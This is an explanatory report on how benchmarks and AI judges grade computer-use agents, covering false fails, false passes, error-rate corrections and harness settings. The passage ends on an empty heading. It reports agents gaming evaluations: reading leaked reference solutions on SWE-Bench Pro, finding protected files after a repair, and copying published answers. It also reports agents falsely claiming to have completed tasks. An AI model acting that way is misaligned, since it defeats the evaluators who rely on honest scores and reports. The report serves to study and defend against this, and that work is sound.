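|---|---|---|---|
| The two models, on the verdict | 150 | 92.7% | 0.71 |
| The two human groups, on the verdict | 104 | 85.6% | 0.59 |
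| One human group and one model, on the verdict | 104 | 76.0% to 81.7% | 0.19 to 0.32 |

Agreement among all four reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.36. The 104 trajectories include every case that divided the models, so agreement on a random sample would be higher. The share of the 104 verdicts that a reviewer called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The 95% interval reflects only the sample size, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from disagreement among reviewers.

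The number of grading errors reviewers find also depends on the evidence they have. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model's count of false fails fell from 14 to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6. A benchmark that publishes only text logs would therefore look more accurate than it is.

The audit's main limitation is that it covers only failures, so it can show that a score is too low but not that it is too high.

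### What went wrong in the genuine failures

Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures:

| Type of mistake | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and verification | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36 cases) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Going around in circles without finding another plan (20 cases) |
| Execution and grounding | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen (9 cases) |
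| Other or ambiguous | 11.5% | |

One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

This is a big change from 2024, when Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of failed attempts. The two studies used different agents and definitions, and an inaccurate click in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. Still, the agents' main weakness seems to have shifted from clicking inaccurately to not noticing when a click has no effect.

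*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.5. In 32 of 102 genuine failures, the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. Including repeated actions, repeated searches and navigation loops brings the total to 44.

The diagnoses are less reliable than the verdicts. The two models' agreement on the diagnoses had a kappa of only 0.41. Most of their 74 disagreements must have been about the cause, since they disagreed on the verdict in only about 11 cases. Planning loops and ineffective repetition are especially easy to confuse, because an agent looks much the same in both.

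### Correcting for wrong failure verdicts

If the share of wrong failure verdicts is known, the simplest correction is to add them back:

```
corrected rate = p + w × (1 − p)

p = published completion rate
w = share of failure verdicts that are wrong
```

An agent scored at 43% has 57% of its tasks marked as failures. Applying the OSWorld figure of 17.5% to those failures adds about 10 points, so the corrected rate is 53%. An agent scored at 86% has 14% marked as failures, so the same correction adds about 2.5 points and gives 88.5%. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 43 points to about 35.5.

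This correction slightly overstates completion rates because it counts broken tasks as completed. It would be better to remove the broken tasks from the benchmark and change only the false fails to passes. That gives corrected rates of about 52% and 88.4%, so the difference here is small.

A bigger problem is the assumption that 17.5% applies to both agents. Suppose that exactly 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to pass with correct work, because the reference answer is wrong or the checker demands something that nobody asked for:

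| Published score | Failures | Failures caused by faulty tasks | Wrong share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 57 | 10 | 17.5% |
| 86% | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100% |

As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes of its own, but the faulty tasks remain. The right correction at 86% would then be 10 points instead of 2.5. An agent that did everything correctly would score 90%, the highest score attainable by honest work.

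Some evidence suggests that the share of failures that are false rises with an agent's ability. Cui and colleagues had two people review the failures of two agents on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.9%, and both reviewers agreed that 34 of its failures, about 21%, were false. Counting those as successes would raise its score to 65%. For a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 22.4%, the paper's accuracy figures imply that only about 8% to 11% of failures were false. This makes sense because an agent has to complete a task before a checker can wrongly reject its work.

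Strict checkers also don't set a sharp limit on completion rates in a real benchmark. Many reject only some valid solutions, so an agent can still pass by choosing the solution the builder had in mind. Developers who test on the same tasks for months may, even unintentionally, end up with agents that choose that solution more often.

A pass on a faulty task can be suspicious. In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill gaps in a table with the average and then find the median price. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference answer was 24.93. If the builders haven't corrected that answer, an agent that passes either made the same mistake they did or got the number from somewhere else.

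False fails can also distort comparisons between settings. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, with two step budgets and with or without written guidance on how to do the tasks. They reviewed every failure and corrected about 8% to 11% of them:

| Step budget | Guidance | Checker's score | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 29.7% | 35.2% |
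| 15 | Yes | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| 25 | No | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| 25 | Yes | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The checker scored the agent 3.6 points lower when it had ten extra steps without guidance, but after review the difference was much smaller, only a single task. Each setting was run only once, so a difference that small could be chance.

### How often passes are wrong

A complete correction needs the share of passes that are false:

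```
corrected rate = p × (1 − f) + w × (1 − p)

f = share of passes that are false
```

False passes matter more as scores rise. At a score of 43%, about 23% of passes would have to be false to cancel out the 10 points lost to wrong failure verdicts. At 86%, if 17.5% of failure verdicts were still wrong, only about 3% of passes would have to be false. So for today's leading agents, nobody can tell whether the score is too high or too low without checking the passes.

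Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 attempts by web agents using four models, then compared the labels with the checkers' grades. The experts rejected about 16% of the attempts that the checkers had passed. The checkers had passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful.

On WebArena, about 21% of passes were false. Xue and colleagues, who break down the same data by benchmark, report that WebArena's checkers accepted 53.8% of real successes. This figure isn't directly comparable with Dong and colleagues' 21.7%, because it is a share of real successes and theirs is a share of failure verdicts. Averaged over the four agents, the completion rate was about 26% according to the checkers and 38% according to the experts. These figures imply that about 24% of failure verdicts were wrong, which is close to what Dong and colleagues found in their small sample of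 the same collection.

The errors affected some agents more than others. Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o when graded by WebArena's checkers (29.5% to 25.6%), but lower when graded by the experts (33.3% to 42.3%).

But the experts may have been too lenient. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert re-examined 30 of the clearest successes in the collection and rejected eight. In one of these, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. If this sample is typical, false passes are more common than Lù and colleagues estimated, and false fails are rarer.

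The 2026 evidence on OSWorld-Verified is more reassuring. Cui and colleagues manually reviewed every attempt that the checkers had passed and found no false passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had about 200 passes, so if the reviewers missed nothing, its false-pass rate is unlikely to be much above 1.5%. Some checkers can still be lax, as Epoch AI found, because a lax checker gives a false pass only when an agent makes a mistake that the checker overlooks. Most agents asked to zoom out a little, for example, will do so correctly.

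The result may not hold for stronger agents, since the two in this study scored only 56% and 22%. An agent that scores 90% has passed many tasks that these two failed, and faulty tasks are probably overrepresented among those. The reviewers also saw only trajectories that the checker had accepted, and knowing the grade may have made them less critical.

### Passes earned without doing the work

In most of the false passes above, the agent tried to do the task and made a mistake. An agent can also pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding the answer instead of working it out.

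Contamination is the most familiar way for an agent to get the answers without doing the task. If a benchmark's tasks and answers are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the trajectory may not reveal it. An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. OSWorld is exposed to both problems because its reference files are public and its virtual machines are online. Epoch AI notes that an agent could in principle download part of the target state, often a single file, but knows of no case of this happening.

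Dong and colleagues recommend different precautions for different environments. On self-hosted sites, testers can limit network access to an approved list. On the live web, looking things up is part of the job, so they suggest dating the tasks and logging the sources the agent visits. Inside a company, testers should keep the answers out of the agent's search index and old test logs out of its training data.

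The best measurements of shortcuts come from coding and terminal benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passes at the company Scale AI, using model judges to read each trajectory. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut and that the shortcut affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation was:

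| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Usually the agent had read a reference solution that the builders had left accessible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Luo and colleagues report rates between 0% and 13% for recent models. The recent drop may reflect better-behaved models, but it may also reflect a different setup, because the researchers didn't standardize network access or other conditions.

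These figures don't carry over directly to agents that work through a screen, because a spreadsheet task, for example, rarely has its solution stored next to it. But many computer-use agents now have a terminal and a browser and run on the same models, so a low rate of false passes in early 2026 may not hold for later agents.

### Audits and repairs

The most basic defense is to keep the answers and the grading program out of the agent's reach. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) presents SplitBench, which does this for coding benchmarks. SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may control everything in its own container, so it stores the answers elsewhere. OSWorld has part of this protection because its harness copies the result out of the virtual machine before grading it.

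Builders can also attack their own benchmark first. Luo and colleagues describe an automated auditor called BenchJack that scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without doing the intended tasks. Another project audited 1,968 tasks and found that an attacker could cheat on 16% of them using only the task description. These audits reveal ways to cheat, but builders still need to review real trajectories to find out whether agents use them.

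*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with repeated feedback, describes a review of its grading during construction. In a game-playing task, one agent made 311 submissions, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484. Reporting only the best score would have rewarded persistence and luck as well as skill. The developers limited the number of submissions, tested agents on hidden variations of the tasks, and cut network access where the answers were public.

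A grading program can be audited in the same way. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of computer-use agents in changing environments, takes a record of a real attempt, alters part of the evidence and tests whether the evaluator reaches the correct verdict. One alteration shifts the recorded times so that a mid-task change appears at the wrong moment, which a checker that looks only at the final booking could miss. The researchers had AI models design many of the cases and disputed 19 of the 56 expected verdicts in one set, so the test cases need checking too.

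Repairs can also fail. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach a protected solution, and replaying the old attempt confirmed that it no longer worked. But in one in seven new attempts, the agent found protected material in another copy elsewhere on the machine. After they removed that copy and reran the task, no agent reached the material and one passed legitimately.

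In another task, three models copied a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it from the files provided. After the researchers cut off internet access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

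## Grading with an AI judge that reads the screenshots

A checker needs access to the result and a description of a correct one, but testers often have neither on a live website. They can't query an airline's database to see whether a booking went through, and today's cheapest flight may not be the cheapest tomorrow. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), only 22.3% of the tasks had stable correct answers that could be listed. The others had answers that changed over time, had too many valid answers to list, or were open-ended, such as writing a summary.

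People can grade such attempts, but slowly. To test AI judges, Sun, Cheng and colleagues had people label 1,019 attempts by computer-use agents (*OSReward*, 2026). The labeling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per attempt. Developers therefore often use a judge, an AI model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task. Judging all 1,019 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100.

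### What three judges receive

Hongliang He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with human graders 75.3% of the time when it received only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it received all of them.

Xue and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. Agents often claim in their final answer to have done things they haven't, and the judge tends to accept the claim. Long attempts also produce more screenshots than the model can handle well. Their own judge, WebJudge, lists the key points of the task, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then uses only the relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the attempt succeeded. When both judges used o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts by six web agents, compared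 with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

The third judge is Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*.

| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 or so | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
| List of actions | No | Yes | Yes |
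| Agent's final answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written criteria with points | No | No | Yes |

Leaving out the final answer protects WebJudge from false claims, but it can also hide failures. In one task, an agent that had to list maps of Brooklyn neighborhoods found the right page and extracted the names, but never gave them to the user. A judge that doesn't receive the final answer would probably miss this.

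The agent's commentary can also mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but described it as the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted the description.

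### How the Universal Verifier grades an attempt

One of Rosset and colleagues' examples is a request to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The Universal Verifier grades an attempt as follows:

1. **It writes the criteria from the task alone.** Here they are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission. In early versions, one model call wrote the criteria and scored the attempt, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
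2. **It scores the attempt from the text record.** This first pass uses the agent's actions and claims without the screenshots.
3. **It matches screenshots to criteria.** A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the system keeps the best few per criterion. A page from the magazine may matter for the first criterion and the checkout page for the third.
4. **It rescores the attempt on the visual evidence.** If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts. In the face wash task, the agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
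5. **It looks for side effects.** An agent that was asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, for instance, added the part to the cart.
6. **It gives a process grade and an outcome grade.** It can run the later steps several times and take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

An attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, many of them in parallel.

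Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement to better criteria. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An earlier version of the system also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The attempt failed with 5 of 9 points under those criteria, but passed with 5 of 6 once the extra ones were removed.

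The criteria also have to be independent, or an agent loses points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice, but not again for reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. For example, if the user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no such flight, the criterion about the price doesn't count.

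### Process and outcome

The process grade measures how well the agent worked:

```
process score = points earned / points available

(counting only the criteria that applied)
```

A score of at least 0.8 counts as a process success. The outcome grade is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process and outcome grades differ mainly when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full process credit, even though the user doesn't have the product. Only the outcome grade corresponds to a completion rate. The process grade helps developers see whether the agent or the website caused a failure, but people agree on it less often because they have to decide how much effort was reasonable.

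*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) extends process grading with a judge that examines every step and decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the agent made progress. This can require sending hundreds of screenshots in one request, which worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

### Why agreement needs a correction for chance

An AI judge's agreement with human graders can be high simply because most attempts fail. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, human graders and an AI judge each passed 29 of 245 attempts, but only 22 of these were the same. They agreed on 231 attempts, or 94.3%, even though about a quarter of the judge's passes were attempts the human graders had failed.

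Cohen's kappa, the measure that the previous section used for agreement among reviewers, compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

```
kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A = observed agreement
C = agreement expected by chance
```

Two graders who each passed 29 attempts at random would agree on about 79.1% of all attempts, mostly because both would fail the same ones. Kappa is therefore (94.3 − 79.1) / (100 − 79.1), or about 0.73.

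Neither number shows which way the judge errs, so it's better to report two error rates as well. The false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful attempts that it fails. In this example they are 7 of 216 (3%) and 7 of 29 (24%). The shares of wrong verdicts in the previous section had different denominators, the numbers of attempts that a checker had passed or failed.

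### How often the judges are wrong

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to measure these error rates. It has two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own experts labeled 140 attempts, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labeled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The outcome results were:

| Judge (model) | False passes, 140 set | False fails, 140 set | Kappa, 140 set | False passes, 106 set | False fails, 106 set | Kappa, 106 set |
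|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed attempt in the 140 set, but it rejects about a third of the successes. Giving the other judges a newer model makes them stricter, but they are still much less accurate than the Universal Verifier, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from its design. But the model matters too. When they ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, its false-pass rate on the 140 set was 36%.

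These results are less reliable than they look. The developers used the 140 set to tune the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments, so its score there is probably somewhat too high. For the other set, annotators first graded each attempt without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their grades. The table uses the labels from this second stage, which the verdict may have influenced.

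| Outcome grades, 106 set | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier's false-pass rate | 5% | 4% |
| Universal Verifier's false-fail rate | 62% | 35% |
| Kappa, Universal Verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, two people | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The paper claims that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. For outcomes, this therefore holds only after people have read the verifier's reasoning. Before that, it agreed with them clearly less and rejected most of the attempts they considered successful. The claim holds up better for process grades. Kappa was 0.43 between the verifier and people who hadn't seen its verdict, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 between two people, depending on how they expressed the grade.

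### Evidence from other judges

The largest test of judges is Sun, Cheng and colleagues' *OSReward*, which covers web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android tasks. They tested 27 models, giving each the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of attempts correctly. On 284 especially hard attempts, many of which had divided the human annotators, it was right 69.7% of the time. A judge that marked every hard attempt as a failure would have done about as well, because roughly 70% of them were failures.

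Across all 27 models, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. The judges seemed to rely mostly on the text. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. That is no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge graded the same input again. A majority vote of the three best judges improved accuracy by only about one point, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

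In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges agreed more closely with people, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87 on 126 attempts. But agreement was again lowest when the evidence was visual.

Judges may also favor their own model. He and colleagues used three models both as agents and as judges:

| Judge | GPT-4V agent | Claude 3 Opus agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
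| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each judge ranked its own model first, but newer evidence is mixed. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a phone benchmark, a Gemini judge passed GPT models' attempts slightly more often than a GPT judge did, which is the opposite of what favoritism would produce.

Replacing a retired judge model can change an agent's score. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade WebVoyager attempts because GPT-4V is no longer available. In He and colleagues' table, switching the judge from GPT-4V to GPT-4o is enough to raise the GPT-4V agent's score by about six points.

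Another approach is to let the judge collect its own evidence. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that can read files and databases on the machine after an attempt, and can decline to decide. On OSWorld it had a false-pass rate of 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge using the same model. It reached a decision on 78% of attempts. The reference grades came from OSWorld's checkers, which sometimes reject correct work, so some attempts counted as false passes may have been correct. This approach also needs access to the machine, and testers can't access the servers behind a live website.

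### The same attempts with a different judge

Rosset and colleagues regraded attempts by Fara-7B and by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The benchmark's own judge is WebVoyager's in the first two rows and WebJudge in the last two:

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
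| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |

The GPT-5 agent's score fell by almost 20 points on WebVoyager and by more than 13 on Online-Mind2Web, although its attempts hadn't changed. Fara-7B's WebVoyager score fell by half.

The Universal Verifier rejects many successes, so treating its lower completion rates as the true ones would be a mistake. Of the GPT-5 agent's 593 attempts on WebVoyager, the original judge passed about 124 that the Universal Verifier failed. Unless the two judges share many errors, the true completion rate is between 71% and 91%. Having people grade a sample of the 124 would narrow this range at modest cost.

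### Working back to the true rate

If the judge's two error rates are known, the rate it will report follows from the true rate:

```
r = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

r = rate the judge reports
p = true completion rate
a = false-pass rate
b = false-fail rate
```

The first term counts successes the judge correctly passes, and the second counts failures it wrongly passes. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks. A judge that passes 45% of failures and fails 24% of successes, like WebVoyager's on the 140 set, would report a completion rate of 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 57.4%. A judge that passes 1% of failures and fails 32% of successes, like the Universal Verifier, would report 27.8%.

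| True rate | WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.2% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| 40% | 57.4% | 40.0% | 27.8% |
| 80% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 54.6% |

When an agent's true completion rate is 40%, WebJudge reports exactly 40%, but only because it wrongly passes as many failures as it wrongly rejects successes. It still misgrades 26% of the attempts. When the true rate is 80%, all three judges report too low a rate, because there are few failures to pass by mistake and many successes to reject. The judges also understate the differences between agents. WebVoyager's judge would show a gap of only 12.4 points between an agent that completes 40% of tasks and one that completes 80%.

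Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

```
p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

Correcting for each judge's error rates turns both the first judge's 57.4% and the second judge's 27.8% into a completion rate of 40%. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction fails if the denominator is zero, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. A judge with a denominator of zero passes failures as often as successes, so its verdicts carry no information. A small denominator is also a problem because it magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

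```
variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m0 + p² × b(1 − b)/m1 ] / (1 − a − b)²

n  = attempts graded by the judge alone
m0 = failed attempts in the human-labeled sample
m1 = successful attempts in the human-labeled sample
```

The 140 set contains about 59 failures and 81 successes. With a sample of that size and a benchmark of 600 tasks, a corrected rate of 40% has a 95% margin of about 8 points either way for the Universal Verifier. For WebVoyager's judge, the margin is about 30 points either way, which is too wide for the correction to be useful.

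The correction also assumes that the error rates apply to the agent being graded, but CUAVerifierBench measured them on Fara-7B. Applying the Universal Verifier's rates from the 140 set to the GPT-5 agent's 71.0% on WebVoyager gives a corrected rate of 104%. Applying the original judge's rates to its score of 90.6% gives 147%. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so at least some of the error rates must be different for GPT-5's attempts at these tasks.

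Such differences can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, a GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues tested gave Qwen2.5-VL 52.6% and the GPT-4o agent 50.0%, although the experts had put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead. Correcting both scores with the same set of error rates can't fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Correcting a judge's scores with shared error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on written biology questions. One was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's.

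### Disputes about the human labels

All of these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, which is uncertain. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their collection, AgentRewardBench, and their experts confirmed no more than 70% of any judge's passes. But in the recheck described in the previous section, Rosset and colleagues rejected eight of 30 attempts that those experts had passed.

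Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of labeled successes that were wrong, so it can't be compared with the judges' false-pass rates. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%. The recheck covered only labeled successes, so it couldn't find labels that were too strict. The expert also applied the guidelines of a team that had built an unusually strict judge.

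The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues accept small departures from the request if the agent achieves the user's main aim. They ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, or leave out a conference's second venue when asked where it takes place. Sun, Cheng and colleagues fail an answer that the agent didn't obtain or check on the computer, even if it is right. The same judge can look too strict under one rule and too lenient under the other.

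On reconsideration, the Browserbase annotators changed 34 outcome grades, 31 of them from success to failure. The published figures imply that the human success rate fell from about 28% to 16%. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, then saw a cheaper one in the filtered results. But people who read only one side's argument may also defer to it. To separate correction from deference, a study could show annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict, or give the disputed attempts to new reviewers without saying which label came from the judge.

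### How to validate a judge

The following procedure combines the safeguards in these studies:

1. **Define success and fix the judge.** Write down how to treat blocked websites, small departures from the instruction and unrequested changes. Record the exact model, prompt and choice of screenshots. If any of these changes, validate the judge again and regrade the old attempts.
2. **Take a random sample from every agent in the comparison.** *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, took 20 attempts from each of five agents. That is enough to reveal gross problems but not to estimate error rates well. To show with 95% confidence that a false-pass rate is below about 5%, a tester needs about 60 failed attempts without a single false pass. Attempts used to tune the judge don't count.
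3. **Have at least two people grade each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict.** In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts did this with exactly the information that the judge had. This tests the judge's reading of the evidence. To find out whether the evidence itself is sufficient, some graders should also inspect the final state of the website or files.
4. **Measure agreement among the people before they discuss their grades.** New reviewers can then settle the disagreements, again without knowing the judge's verdict.
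5. **Report the false-pass rate, false-fail rate and kappa for each agent, with intervals.** Total agreement alone can hide errors that cancel out.
6. **Run the judge again on the same attempts** and report how many verdicts change.
7. **Correct the completion rate only if the error rates are good enough.** If 1 − a − b is small, or differs clearly between agents, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim. When each agent has its own random human-labeled sample, a safer correction starts from the human result:

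```
corrected rate = H + k × (J − S)

H = completion rate in the sample, according to people
J = completion rate on all attempts, according to the judge
S = completion rate in the sample, according to the judge
k = weight, close to 0 for a poor judge
```

If the judge is poor, this method relies on the human grades, so the size of the human-graded sample limits the estimate's precision. If the sample deliberately includes a larger share of successes or failures than the full set of attempts, Lee and colleagues' analysis favors the Rogan–Gladen correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the full set.

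## Settings that change the score: step limits, tools and access to code

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, even with a perfect grader. Whoever runs the test decides how many steps the agent may take, how long the model may reason, how sharp its screenshots are and whether it can run code. Changing such settings has moved scores by from a point or two to more than 30 points. Some settings also change what the score measures. For example, an agent with a terminal may hardly need the screen.

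### Step budgets and batched actions

If a task needs more actions than the step limit allows, no agent can complete it by clicking. According to Epoch AI, about 12% of OSWorld's tasks need more than 20 actions even if the agent makes no mistakes, and about 5% need more than 50. With one action per step and no scripts, a perfect agent's completion rate would be at most about 88% with a limit of 20 steps and about 95% with a limit of 50.

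Real agents also use steps on mistakes, so the step limit can matter on short tasks too. OpenAI's first Computer-Using Agent scored 32.6% on OSWorld with 50 steps. Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's launch figure, with a different step limit, was 38.1%.

On long tasks, a low step limit stops the agent in the middle of its work. *OSWorld 2.0* tested limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort averaged 318 tool calls per task, more than twice the smallest limit. Extra steps don't help much if the agent is stuck, though. In Gan and colleagues' WebArena-Lite runs, ten more steps made almost no difference once reviewers had corrected the grades.

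A step budget is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a step. Some harnesses allow one action per step, while others let the model send several at once. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes one setup that allows up to four actions per step, so its budget of 20 steps allows as many as 80 actions. Batching saves time because the model doesn't need a new screenshot after every click, but if the first click misses, the rest of the batch may run on the wrong screen.

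*LongHorizon-Harness* lists official OSWorld 2.0 results with and without batching. With batching, the completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7 and from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8. These gains are roughly two to five tasks out of 108, and Opus 4.7's partial score didn't rise, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Reasoning effort and output limits

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort for its published OSWorld-Verified score of 83.4%. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the model's default is "high", two levels lower. Someone who uses the default may get a lower completion rate than the published one.

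More effort usually helps, but not always. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which the model runs a vending machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort and $2,992 at maximum effort. Opus 4.7 did better at maximum effort.

The harness also limits how many tokens the model can produce in one turn, and reasoning normally counts toward this limit. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning ends the turn without acting. A low limit can therefore lower scores most at the highest effort settings, where developers usually measure their best scores.

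### Screen resolution and zoom

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so large screenshots have to be shrunk. In a test of clicking accuracy, Anthropic reduced images to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Claude Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Claude Mythos 5. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a 20-pixel icon would shrink to about 8 pixels for the older model and 13 for the newer one.

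The test, ScreenSpot-Pro, asks the model to find 1,581 buttons and other elements in screenshots of professional software. On average, each element covers less than 0.1% of the screen. Anthropic ran the test with and without tools for cropping the image and processing it in Python:

| Model | Longest side of image | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1,568 pixels | 79.3% | 93.0% |
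| Claude Mythos 5 | 2,576 pixels | 87.3% | 90.7% |

The model with sharper images was 8 points ahead without tools but slightly behind with them. The models differ in other ways too, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. The effect of the tools is clearer because it can be measured on a single model. In an earlier test by Anthropic, they raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 83.1%. Completion rates on OSWorld probably depend less on zooming, since many of its buttons are larger and an agent that misses can try again.

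### How repairs to a harness raised Anthropic's scores

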